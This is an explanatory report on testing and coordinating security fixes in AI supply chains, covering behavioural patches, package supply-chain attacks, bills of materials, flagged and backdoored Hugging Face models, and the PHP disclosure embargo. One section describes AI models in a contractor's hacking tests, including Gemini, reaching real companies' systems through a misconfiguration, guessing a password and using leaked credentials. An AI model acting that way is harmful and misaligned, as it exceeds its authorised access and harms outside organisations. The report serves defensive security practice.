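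Behavioural patches are rarely fixes of the second kind, because no simple software check can separate dangerous advice, such as a double dose, from safe advice. For example, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 with a success rate of over 99%, but that figure applies only to the technique that researchers had reported. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier works against other techniques.

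Even code fixes can be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the flaw. They say a correct patch must block the known attack and pass the software's tests, but that meeting both conditions is not enough to show the patch is correct.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, show how to test a patch more thoroughly. They searched 2,888 published flaws linked to open-source AI software and found 41 that attackers can exploit only through something a language model does, such as writing a database command that the software then runs. Of these, 21 had the highest severity rating. They compared the 41 with 75 flaws in AI software that attackers can exploit without involving a model.

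For each flaw, the researchers began with a published attack and wrote variants that exploited the same fault in other ways. They kept a variant only if it worked on the old version and the official fix blocked it. They replayed the same malicious outputs each time instead of using a live model, so chance would not affect the results. A patch passed only if the software still built, every attack failed and normal functions still worked.

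The tested patches came from five AI repair tools, each paired with up to four models, for a total of 20 combinations. Each combination had one try at every flaw in a language it supported. On average, the combinations fixed 25.8% of the flaws that involve a model and 36.6% of the others. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, did almost as well on flaws that involve a model (54%) as on the others (56%).

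The tools' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. The published counts add up to 135 successes in 400 attempts on flaws where software runs code that the model has written, but only five in 64 on flaws where it displays the model's output unsafely. One failed patch for the second type of flaw, in a chatbot interface called ChuanhuChatGPT, blocked three versions of an attack but missed a fourth because messages in a certain format skipped the new check. The official fix avoids this by cleaning every message just before the software displays it.

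These results don't show how often suppliers' own patches fail, because Ma and colleagues discarded any variant that the official fix didn't block. But the software firm can use the same method to test a supplier's behavioural patch. If the supplier says it has fixed the double-dose advice, the firm could write 40 versions of the question, with different medicines, spellings and languages. It could send ten to the supplier as examples and keep the other 30 for testing, so that the supplier can't tune the patch to them. If all 30 answers were good, the failure rate on similar questions would probably be below about 10%. The firm would need many more tests to rule out an occasional dangerous dose.

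### Whether it breaks something else

Patches that block an attack often block legitimate use too. In the study by Ma and colleagues, repair tools produced 469 patches that failed. Of these, 219 kept normal functions working but let at least one attack through, and 120 stopped every attack but broke a normal function. The paper reports that 72.3% of "the generated patches" passed only one of the two kinds of test, but 72.3% is the share of failed patches that did so.

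One of the failures was in LlamaIndex, a toolkit that lets a model write database queries. Attackers could use the ATTACH command to create files on the server. A repair tool blocked the word "attach", which also blocked harmless queries that contained it. The developers' fix used a database feature that refuses the action itself, so queries can still contain the word.

A supplier's patch for a security flaw needs the same two-sided test. For the appointment tool, the firm should check that patients can't see anyone else's records and that they can still see their own. It should also test a parent who manages a child's appointments, because a rule that shows records only to the logged-in patient could lock the parent out.

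A patch can also stop older versions of the software from working. In spring 2026, OpenAI twice replaced the certificate that identifies its Mac apps as genuine, and warned that older versions might stop working, first after 8 May and then after 12 June. A company that planned to stay on an early release with the first new certificate had to update again about five weeks later.

### Whether it is authentic

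OpenAI replaced the certificates because attackers had put malicious code into software it uses. That spring, several attacks spread through updates and build tools, which programmers often install automatically.

One attack affected LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from many suppliers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions that searched users' machines for passwords and cloud keys appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. They stayed there for about 40 minutes, and VentureBeat reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process.

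Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because the image installs exact versions of its components. Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received a malicious one, including people who installed it only because another program they used depended on it.

A week later, on 31 March, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI says this happened because the process used a label that could move to new code, much like a model alias, and had no minimum age for new packages. The process had access to the signing certificate, which OpenAI replaced even though it concluded that the attackers probably hadn't stolen it.

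The third attack began on 11 May. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in six minutes attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' computers. These computers didn't yet have the stronger controls that OpenAI had been introducing since the Axios attack.

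The attackers stole a limited number of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates for its apps, which OpenAI replaced as a precaution. OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, accessed user data or signed malware with its certificates.

OpenAI announced this on 13 May but planned to cancel the old Mac certificate only on 12 June. Cancelling it at once could have stopped customers from installing or first opening genuine apps they had already downloaded. In the meantime, OpenAI blocked new notarisations with the old certificate. Notarisation is a check by Apple, and by default a Mac blocks a newly downloaded app that lacks it. A fake app would therefore work only if the user overrode the Mac's warning. OpenAI said it would cancel the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

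A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that this person was the supplier or that the file is harmless. Reviewing the source code can also miss an attack. The attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI while the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who had reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

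Provenance records are meant to show which repository and build process produced a package. The malicious TanStack packages had valid ones. Endor Labs, a security company, explains that TanStack's settings trusted its whole repository instead of one protected branch and one build process. This let the attackers publish through TanStack's real system. The records correctly showed where the packages came from, but they couldn't show whether the code was safe.

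Signatures are still worth checking, because otherwise an attacker doesn't need to steal a key or take over a build system. The Hacker News reports that Ollama's Windows updater didn't check signatures, and that this flaw was still unpatched more than 90 days after researchers reported it. The affected versions include 0.17.1, which fixed the memory leak. Windows users were therefore advised to turn off automatic updates, which meant installing later security fixes by hand.

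Waiting a day before installing new packages would probably have protected a customer from both the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks. The harmful LiteLLM packages were available for 40 minutes, and VentureBeat reports that the security company StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in that time.

The hospital's own test messages are unlikely to catch an attack like this. Malware can copy passwords without changing what the assistant tells a patient about a swollen calf, so all 1,000 of the software firm's test cases could pass. The firm should also install the update on an isolated machine and check which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.

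### What to ask for in the contract

The hospital can ask for some protection against all these problems before it signs a contract. The table compares useful terms with what suppliers will probably offer, judging by their public documents and recent behaviour.

| Term | What the hospital should ask for | What suppliers have published or done |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning of changes to models, prompts, filters and serving software, with security fixes clearly labelled | OpenAI promises six months before it retires a generally available model; Ollama didn't label its fix |
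| Version identifiers | The exact version of every part, and a checksum for downloaded files | Five of nine developers document a model name that customers can pin; LiteLLM published checksums after the attack |
| Early access | Time to test a new version before it replaces the old one | ETSI's standard recommends previews, but does not require them |
| Test results | What the supplier tested, on which version, including variants of the flaw and harmless cases | None of 13 suppliers publicly linked its safety tests fully to the system customers use |
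| Support for old versions | Security fixes for the old version while the hospital tests the new one | OpenAI gave Mac users about four weeks each time before it stopped supporting old apps |
| Secure releases | The date and scope of the last security test of the supplier's build and release process | OpenAI hired outside investigators after both attacks on its tools |

The last request comes from VentureBeat, which suggests that customers treat a supplier's failure to give a date and scope as a finding in itself. Customers can also ask for the conclusions of any outside investigation. For example, Grafana Labs, a software company that the TanStack attack also affected, published the security firm Mandiant's conclusion that there was no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana Labs delivered to users.

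Most entries in the right-hand column describe public policies or past behaviour, and a supplier can depart from either unless the contract says otherwise. A large developer is unlikely to rewrite its terms for one hospital. The software firm may have more influence, especially if it buys for several hospitals. It can at least promise the hospital that it will pass on every notice within a day of receiving it.

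Open-source projects such as Ollama usually have no contract with their users, so their maintainers don't owe the hospital a patch or a warning. The cloud host can take on some of that responsibility by agreeing to follow the project's releases, install urgent fixes within a set time and report how many servers still lack them. Written permission to test the service also belongs in the hospital's contract with the host.

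## Finding every system that needs the fix

A supplier can send a fix or a warning only to the organisations it knows about. The software firm knows which hospitals bought its assistant, but the maintainers of the open-source software that serves the filter don't know who uses it, because anyone can download the code without giving a name. The hospital may also read about a flaw in that software without knowing that its own assistant depends on it.

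Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe an attack in which nobody had a list of the affected users. Attackers published versions of Ultralytics, a widely used AI package, that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Developers of ComfyUI and comic-translate, two programs that depend on the package, separately raised the alarm after noticing the mining in their own applications. Developers posted more than 150 contributions to the main discussion thread as they worked out what had happened and how to limit the damage. Suppliers can agree on a release date for a fix only once they know who has to be ready by then.

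### What a bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with 17 partner agencies. Each component needs a name, version, producer, licence, hash, and identifier for looking it up in databases of flaws. The list also records which components contain which others. It should include components at every level, so that a buyer who can't find a flawed library on the list can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect the product.

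CISA also wants a new list with every update. Where information is missing, the list's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

These fields apply to AI systems too, but CISA adds none specific to AI. It refers readers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. Following that guidance is voluntary. It adds fields for:

- the model's lineage, meaning the model it came from and any known descendants
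- how the developer trained and fine-tuned it
- a hash of the weights
- the datasets used for training and evaluation, with their origins
- the software and hardware that run the system
- the flow of data between its parts and to outside services
- security controls, such as input and output filters
- where to find known vulnerabilities

The guidance has no separate field for the system prompt or routing. It mentions filters only as an example of a security control, so a supplier could write "input filter" without saying which one. The hospital's filter is itself a model, so it needs a full model entry with its own version and lineage.

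Hosted services are harder to list because they change often. CISA acknowledges that sending a new list after every change could overwhelm the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a list through an API, which would let the hospital save a copy each time it tests the assistant.

### The hospital assistant's list

The software firm is best placed to write the list for the hospital's assistant. It could fill in most of the entries for components it downloads, but few of those for the model it rents.

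| Part | What the firm can record | What is likely to stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Developer, snapshot name, purpose and published limitations | Hash of the weights, base model, most training data |
| Main model's routing and serving software | That the developer runs them | Everything else |
| Filter | Publisher, version, licence, hash of the weights, declared base model | Fine-tuning data, unless the publisher describes it |
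| Filter's serving software | Project, exact version, hash, libraries it contains | Changes the cloud host made and didn't report |
| Document search | Search program, the model that turns text into numbers, date of the leaflet database | That model's origins, if its publisher doesn't declare them |
| Nurse's pager | Supplier, address of the service, data it receives | The supplier's own components |
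| System prompt | Version, date and hash, in a field the firm adds itself | Any hidden instructions from the developer |

The developer knows the missing facts about the main model, but the firm doesn't, so the firm should mark them as unknown. If the developer wrote its own list and left them out, it would have to mark them as withheld. The hospital would then know that the information exists and could ask for it.

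Suppose a researcher announces a flaw in the filter's serving software. The firm can search its lists for the software's name and version and find every affected hospital within minutes. But the developer might also run the main model on that software, and the firm would have to ask the developer to find out.

### Products that contain a flaw but aren't affected

A bill of materials also produces false alarms, because a product can contain a flawed component without being open to attack. For example, the assistant might include a library with a flaw in how it reads images, even though patients can only send text. Every hospital that searched its list would find the library, and many would call the firm.

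The firm can answer them all at once with a machine-readable security advisory. CISA names two formats for this, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) and the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF). An advisory gives a component's status, for example that it is vulnerable and that the supplier is working on a fix. CISA points out that these statements prevent unnecessary work when a trusted source finds that a possible risk isn't real. Here, the firm could say that version 4.2 of the assistant contains the library but isn't affected, because the assistant never passes images to the library.

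The firm has to recheck such a statement after every update. If version 4.3 lets patients send photographs of their wounds, the library is now in use and the statement becomes false.

Statements like this are also less convincing for unwanted behaviour than for faulty code. An engineer can often show that a program never uses a certain function. But if a researcher finds a message that makes the main model recommend a double dose, the firm can't read code to show that its assistant is unaffected. It has to test the assistant with variants of the message, as it would for a behavioural patch.

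### One library behind flaws at three companies

In April 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported similar flaws in AI tools from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. Its research team, Unit 42, traced them to how the tools used Hydra, an open-source library that Meta maintains. Hydra builds parts of a program from a written description and can run any function the description names. The three tools took this description from settings supplied with a model and didn't check it properly, so a doctored model could run an attacker's code when someone loaded it.

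Each supplier then wrote its own fix. The researchers behind FlexTok, a joint project of Apple and the Swiss institute EPFL, updated its code in June. Salesforce fixed its tool, Uni2TS, on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that all three fixes were out by the end of July. All three tools now check the description against a list of permitted items.

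Other projects may need the same fix. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over 100 Python libraries used by models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. The maintainers of each of these have to check whether their library passes descriptions from strangers to Hydra, because using Hydra isn't a flaw in itself. Bills of materials would show which projects need to check, and advisories would show which have done so. Hydra's maintainers added a documentation warning and a list of blocked functions, but Unit 42 found the list easy to bypass, and it hadn't appeared in a release by January 2026.

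The case also shows why the list has to include the software used with a model. Uni2TS and FlexTok load only safetensors files, a format designed to store weights without executable code. The flaw was in the software that read the accompanying settings, so a list with only the model and its file format would have missed it.

Unit 42 had found no attacks using the flaw by December 2025. The flaw was in the tools, so users could protect themselves by updating them, and the publishers of more than 700 models in NeMo's format didn't have to change anything. If a flaw is in the model itself, every copy may need its own repair.

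### Flagged models on Hugging Face

Nguyen, Le and Babar, who described the Ultralytics attack, also measured how far flawed models spread. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) starts with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that appeared in a public database run by the security company Protect AI. The database is built into Hugging Face and relies on automatic scans. By April 2025, it had recorded four million scans of 1.4 million repositories.

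The database can list a model as vulnerable for three kinds of threat. The model's file may run hidden code when loaded, its structure may contain a backdoor that changes the output when triggered, or it may perform unsafe operations while in use. The label therefore has little to do with whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The researchers searched for each model's exact name in public code on GitHub and in Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts. They used each model's own tags to find its parents and descendants.

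| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models that declare a parent | 3,765 (22.2%) | 530 parents; 57 flagged models have a flagged parent |
| Models with declared descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 of them flagged |
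| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These routes combine in the case of one small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative and has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. A scan flagged it because loading its file could run code. It appears in 82 hosted applications and 449 GitHub repositories, five of which also publish ready-to-run packages containing it. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which use the safer safetensors format. The scanner hadn't checked most of the 24, so the lack of a warning on one of them doesn't mean it is safe.

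The descendants are also spread very unevenly. Four of the 136 models account for 206 of the 419 descendants, or about half. Warning the owners of those 206 models would be manageable, as long as the tags are complete.

The lineage figures include 57 flagged models with a flagged parent but 43 flagged descendants of flagged models. These should be the same models, and Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from incomplete tags or different ways of counting.

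The counts are also a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could break into. A program can mention a model without loading it, and the model mentioned most often is one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. The scanner may also have flagged some models wrongly. But the search missed private code, other sharing sites and programs that assemble a model's name as they run. Nguyen and colleagues describe their results as possible exposure, and probably a lower bound.

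They also examined how ordinary Python programs load the flagged models. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged that 553 matched the conditions for the model's flaw. That count is probably too high for up-to-date software, because it includes code that doesn't switch on a safeguard in PyTorch, a popular AI library. The safeguard loads only a model's weights, and according to Unit 42, PyTorch now does this by default.

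A more robust finding is that none of the recurring code patterns checked the model's hash or origin. Hugging Face shows its warnings on the model's page, which programs that download the model automatically don't display.

### What undeclared origins hide

Of the 16,977 flagged models, 13,212 (77.8%) have no declared parent. Some have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. Others are probably copies or fine-tuned versions whose makers didn't tag the parent, but the study can't show how many.

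When someone finds a flaw in a popular base model, its publisher can look up the declared descendants and contact their owners, but can't find undeclared descendants this way. A hash identifies only exact copies, because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its weights and therefore its hash.

Suppose the publisher of the hospital's filter fine-tuned it from an open base model and never said so. If a researcher later finds a backdoor in that base model, the software firm won't know to test the filter, even if it keeps a careful bill of materials. The firm should ask the publisher about the filter's origins before adopting it, and treat a refusal to answer as a risk.

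### Why repairing a base model doesn't repair its descendants

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The publisher of an open-weight model can only remove the download page. People who already have the weights can keep using them and upload them elsewhere under another name.

A fine-tuned descendant is a separate file with its own weights. Suppose one weight in the base model is 2.0, and fine-tuning raises it to 2.3 in the filter. If the base model's publisher later repairs a flaw by lowering the weight to 1.6, the filter's weight is still 2.3. The filter's publisher could add the same 0.3 to the repaired weight, which gives 1.9, but nobody has tested that combination. It might bring back the flaw or make the filter work less well.

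The more reliable option is to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base model and test the result. That takes the original fine-tuning data, some money and a publisher who still maintains the model. If the publisher used LoRA, the fine-tuning is stored in a small, separate add-on that may work with the repaired model, but it was trained with the old weights, so the combination needs testing too.

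An unsafe file format is much easier to fix, because the owner can usually convert the file without retraining the model. Yet 20 of the 24 descendants of the text-judging model hadn't moved to the safer format. Their owners may not have known about the problem, or may have stopped maintaining the models.

Good repairs for models are also scarce. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 753 posts by developers about security problems in AI projects. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, and the suggested fixes were often indirect. The software firm may therefore have to replace a flawed filter with an unrelated one, which means a full retest.

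### A fault at a shared test contractor

Suppliers can also share a flaw through a service that isn't part of their products. In 2026, Meta and Google each acknowledged that one of its models had broken into other companies' systems during a security test. The same contractor, Irregular, ran both tests.

The cybersecurity firm Irregular tests how well AI models can hack by having them attack fictional companies. A set-up mistake gave the models internet access they shouldn't have had. In one test of Google's Gemini in May, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In two other cases, it found login details in public repositories and used them. Google says Gemini stopped each time before doing any harm.

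The developers disclosed these incidents at different times:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| Late July | Irregular tells the affected developers |
| About the same time | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three companies |
| A week later | Meta discloses its incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a newspaper report |

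CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed the incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular linked the incident to the problem in its test environment that Anthropic, which used the same supplier, had disclosed the week before. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, but it is unclear whether Irregular ran that test.

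OpenAI's connection is also less clear. Hindustan Times reports that Irregular was involved in an incident OpenAI disclosed, without saying which. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying The Guardian, identifies the incident as an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. It adds that Irregular reported the May incidents to Google after learning of that break-in.

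If so, about two months passed between Gemini's break-ins and the warning. It isn't known when Irregular first noticed the fault, so the delay may reflect poor monitoring more than a decision to stay silent. Irregular seems to have warned all its customers at about the same time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it has resolved all known issues on its side.

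The shared fault became public when Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents, but Google said nothing publicly about its own until September. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the incidents didn't require public disclosure. ETV Bharat reports that this was because Google's safety checks had worked as intended. Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with the contractor on changes to its tests, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. But an incident that does no harm at one customer can reveal a fault that harms another, so the absence of harm is a weak reason not to disclose a problem at a shared supplier.

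A bill of materials based on the CISA and G7 guidance would probably omit Irregular, because the G7 fields cover outside services that a system uses while it runs, and a contractor's test environment isn't part of the product. Developers and integrators therefore also need to list services used outside the running system, such as testers, data-labelling companies, and the tools that build and sign software. Each entry should record what the service can access and whom to call if it fails.

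Suppose the software firm hires a contractor to attack the hospital's assistant before each release. If the contractor forgets to disconnect the pager, nurses could spend a night responding to fake emergencies. The contract should require the contractor to report any fault in its test environment within a day, including faults it first finds while working for another customer.

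## Releasing one software fix across many organisations

Attackers can learn about a flaw by studying its fix. If the hospital's cloud host hears about a fix to its serving software only when everyone else does, it has to race attackers to install it. Coordinated disclosure can give the host a head start. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainers write a fix, some affected organisations test it in secret, and everyone publishes on an agreed date. An embargo is the promise to stay silent until then.

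### From a private report to an installed fix

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publish widely used guidance for flaws that affect several suppliers. Coordinating a fix usually involves seven steps: reporting the flaw, confirming it, finding the affected suppliers, building the fix, briefing some of those suppliers early, publishing, and following up.

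Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially written message makes the serving software reveal other patients' messages. She should report this to the maintainers through a private channel, which they need to have set up beforehand. Companies that report many flaws often publish the terms on which they do so. For example, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's open-source and commercial software.

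The maintainers then reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. AI has made this step more work. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes a surge of reports about trivial flaws or about things that aren't flaws, such as a program that can do something powerful but that only an administrator can run. Each report can still take hours or days to evaluate.

Next, the maintainers work out which other products contain the flawed code, with help from bills of materials. If many suppliers are affected, or the maintainers don't reply to the researcher, an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over the correspondence.

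Maintainers must be careful to keep a fix secret while they write it, because open-source projects normally work in public. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers not to mention the flaw in a public discussion or push the fix to a public copy of the code. The title of a saved change can also reveal the flaw.

Once the maintainers have a draft fix, they can share it with suppliers who need time to adapt and test it. On the agreed date, the maintainers publish the final fix, a list of the affected versions and a CVE number, which is a public reference number for the flaw.

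Work remains after a fix is published. Tim Willis of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, points out in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that a patch passed from one supplier to another doesn't protect users until they install it. Maintainers also have to deal with mistakes in the fix and with related flaws that people find once they know where to look.

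### The PHP release of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Its maintainers had known since 2024 about a fault in how it handles running out of memory. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that PHP could stop halfway through building a piece of data and jump to its clean-up code, which treated the half-built data as complete. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server by sending a web request with the right content.

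At first, the maintainers didn't see the fault as urgent. According to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*, they wanted a fix that would not break existing programs or force big changes on outside developers, and their search for consensus kept stalling. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that a Calif researcher and OpenAI's researchers each found a way to exploit the fault on 11 August. Wiz, another security company, was working independently. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with one additional flaw, but Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* says Wiz found both of the flaws that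 PHP eventually fixed. Each flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

Developers then worked privately on the fix for about two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. The embargo broke down over less than a day. Most of the October times below come from the Foundation's account, as relayed by Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
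| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on a decoy server that Amazon runs |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces a security release and moves it from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of the attack working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software distributor Chainguard releases ready-made packages containing the fix |
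| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix and the details |

A self-employed consultant who didn't know the CVE numbers were secret posted them on the forum Hacker News. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes his apology. He had no connection to any of the organisations involved. His contact had passed on the warning and told him there was no embargo, as her own contact had told her. Others leaked information too, so his post probably wasn't the only cause of the panic.

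The post wrongly gave both flaws the maximum severity score of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* also treated the 22 October release date given in the post as a mistake, but according to the Foundation this was the original date.

PHP's public notice gave only the time of the release and the number and severity of the flaws. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised administrators to use the hours before the release to list every machine that ran PHP, find out who updated it, and book staff for the afternoon. The hospital could prepare the same way knowing only that a fix to its serving software was coming.

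### Releasing a fix before everyone else

Chainguard had received the fix early, like other distributors, so that its users could update at the agreed time. It released the fix more than six hours before then, which let attackers reverse-engineer it while most users had no fix to install. The Foundation criticised the company for disregarding weeks of joint work. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several other researchers, made the fix public instead of keeping it for his customers, and told the group immediately afterwards.

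Releasing the fix before everyone else protected people who used Chainguard's packages but gave attackers more to use against others. Lorenc's position is easier to understand because the CVE numbers and the video were already out, and an embargo protects less once attackers know something about the flaw. But neither leak included the corrected code, and he could have asked the maintainers to bring the release forward for everyone.

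A temporary block can cause the same problem. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that when a network provider starts to filter out an attack, anyone can send test requests, see which ones it blocks, and work out roughly what the attack looks like. Fastly sells this kind of filtering, so it has a commercial interest in criticising a rival's early move, but the reasoning is sound. This reasoning also qualifies the advice to look for a temporary block before testing a patch. During an embargo, the cloud host should prepare and test the block privately, then turn it on at the agreed time, or earlier if attacks begin.

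Amazon says it remains unclear how the attacker on 17 October knew what to try, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Someone briefed on the flaws may have leaked them, or an attacker may have found them independently, as Wiz did. A leak would be a reason to brief fewer people, while independent discovery would be a reason to release fixes sooner.

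The industry's main tool for keeping such secrets is a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the named recipients may see the information. Amber lets them share it with people who need it within their own organisation and its clients, green with their professional community, and clear with anyone. The labels aren't legally binding, as Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* acknowledges. A warning passed on in conversation can also easily lose its label, so the cloud host should send the hospital a short written notice with the label and release time at the top.

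### What happened after the fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so as a precaution. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website hosting its own guidance.

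Three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. One reason there were so few break-ins is that modern systems shuffle the position of code in memory, which makes this kind of attack hard to carry out reliably. Most of the attack programs shared online didn't work on real systems. The low number is therefore only weak evidence that the broken embargo did no harm, since a flaw easier to exploit could have caused far more damage in the same few hours.

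The assessment has also become less reassuring. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and that a security firm identified dozens of compromised firewalls. PHP runs inside some products that don't look like websites, including firewalls.

More than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix on 19 November, according to the scanning company Censys. This is partly because many of them run PHP 8.1 or older versions, which no longer receive official fixes. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of installations run unsupported versions. The total number of exposed servers is less certain. Censys counted over 50 million, while Akamai cites estimates of roughly two million to more than five million.

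Even organisations that had updated found it hard to confirm that they were safe. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that outside scans wrongly showed some systems as safe and others as vulnerable. PHP's own follow-up shows one way a version number can be unreliable. The maintainers rebuilt their Windows packages to repair a separate flaw in a component called Brotli. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), they added "-1" to the package name, but the version number that PHP reports stayed the same. A hospital checking that number could not have told the repaired package from the flawed one.

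The maintainers also found a related way to run commands on a server, but it works only on servers with an unusual setup. They recommended turning off one feature and left the full fix for the regular November release. They didn't need another emergency release because few systems were at risk and administrators could protect those by changing a single setting.

### OpenAI's proposal for who hears first

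OpenAI used the PHP case to propose a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have the most capable AI models look for ways around it and for similar flaws.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, and a hosting company might test a temporary block.
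3. Governments join. For PHP, they included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After publication, the group issues guidance and helps organisations install the fix.

OpenAI would choose early recipients by their role in protecting others, how long they need to act, and whether they can handle sensitive information. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and the maintainers would make the final decision. Each recipient would get only the information its job requires. A security company might receive log entries that reveal a break-in, while someone testing the fix might need a working attack.

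These criteria can conflict. The hospital's cloud host protects many customers and is probably used to keeping secrets, so it would be a strong candidate for the second stage. The hospital needs more time than the host, which is a reason to tell it early, but it protects only its own patients and has less practice with embargoes. Under this scheme, it would probably hear in the fourth stage or not at all. The maintainers would also have to judge every request for early access, which would be hard for a project with one full-time employee.

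The group would reconsider the date if someone exploited or leaked the flaw, if a public code change revealed it, or if delays in fixing it put users at greater risk. In October, PHP's maintainers brought the release forward after the leak. Their original plan had not prepared them for a partner posting a video.

OpenAI has asked for advice on several problems it hasn't solved, including how long an embargo should last, how to balance wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and what to do about versions that no longer get fixes. It also asks whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to repair a system they own or manage but can no longer log in to. In the longer term, it imagines constant scanning of the whole internet that warns owners or repairs their systems directly. A direct repair would give the hospital an untested update from an organisation it may never have dealt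 with.

### How long a flaw should stay secret

Researchers who report flaws usually set a deadline, after which they publish the details even if there is no fix. Without a deadline, a supplier could leave a flaw open for years. For a long time, the common deadline was 90 days. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a supplier released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix to publish the details, so that users could install it. For example, if the fix came out on day 47, Project Zero published on day 77.

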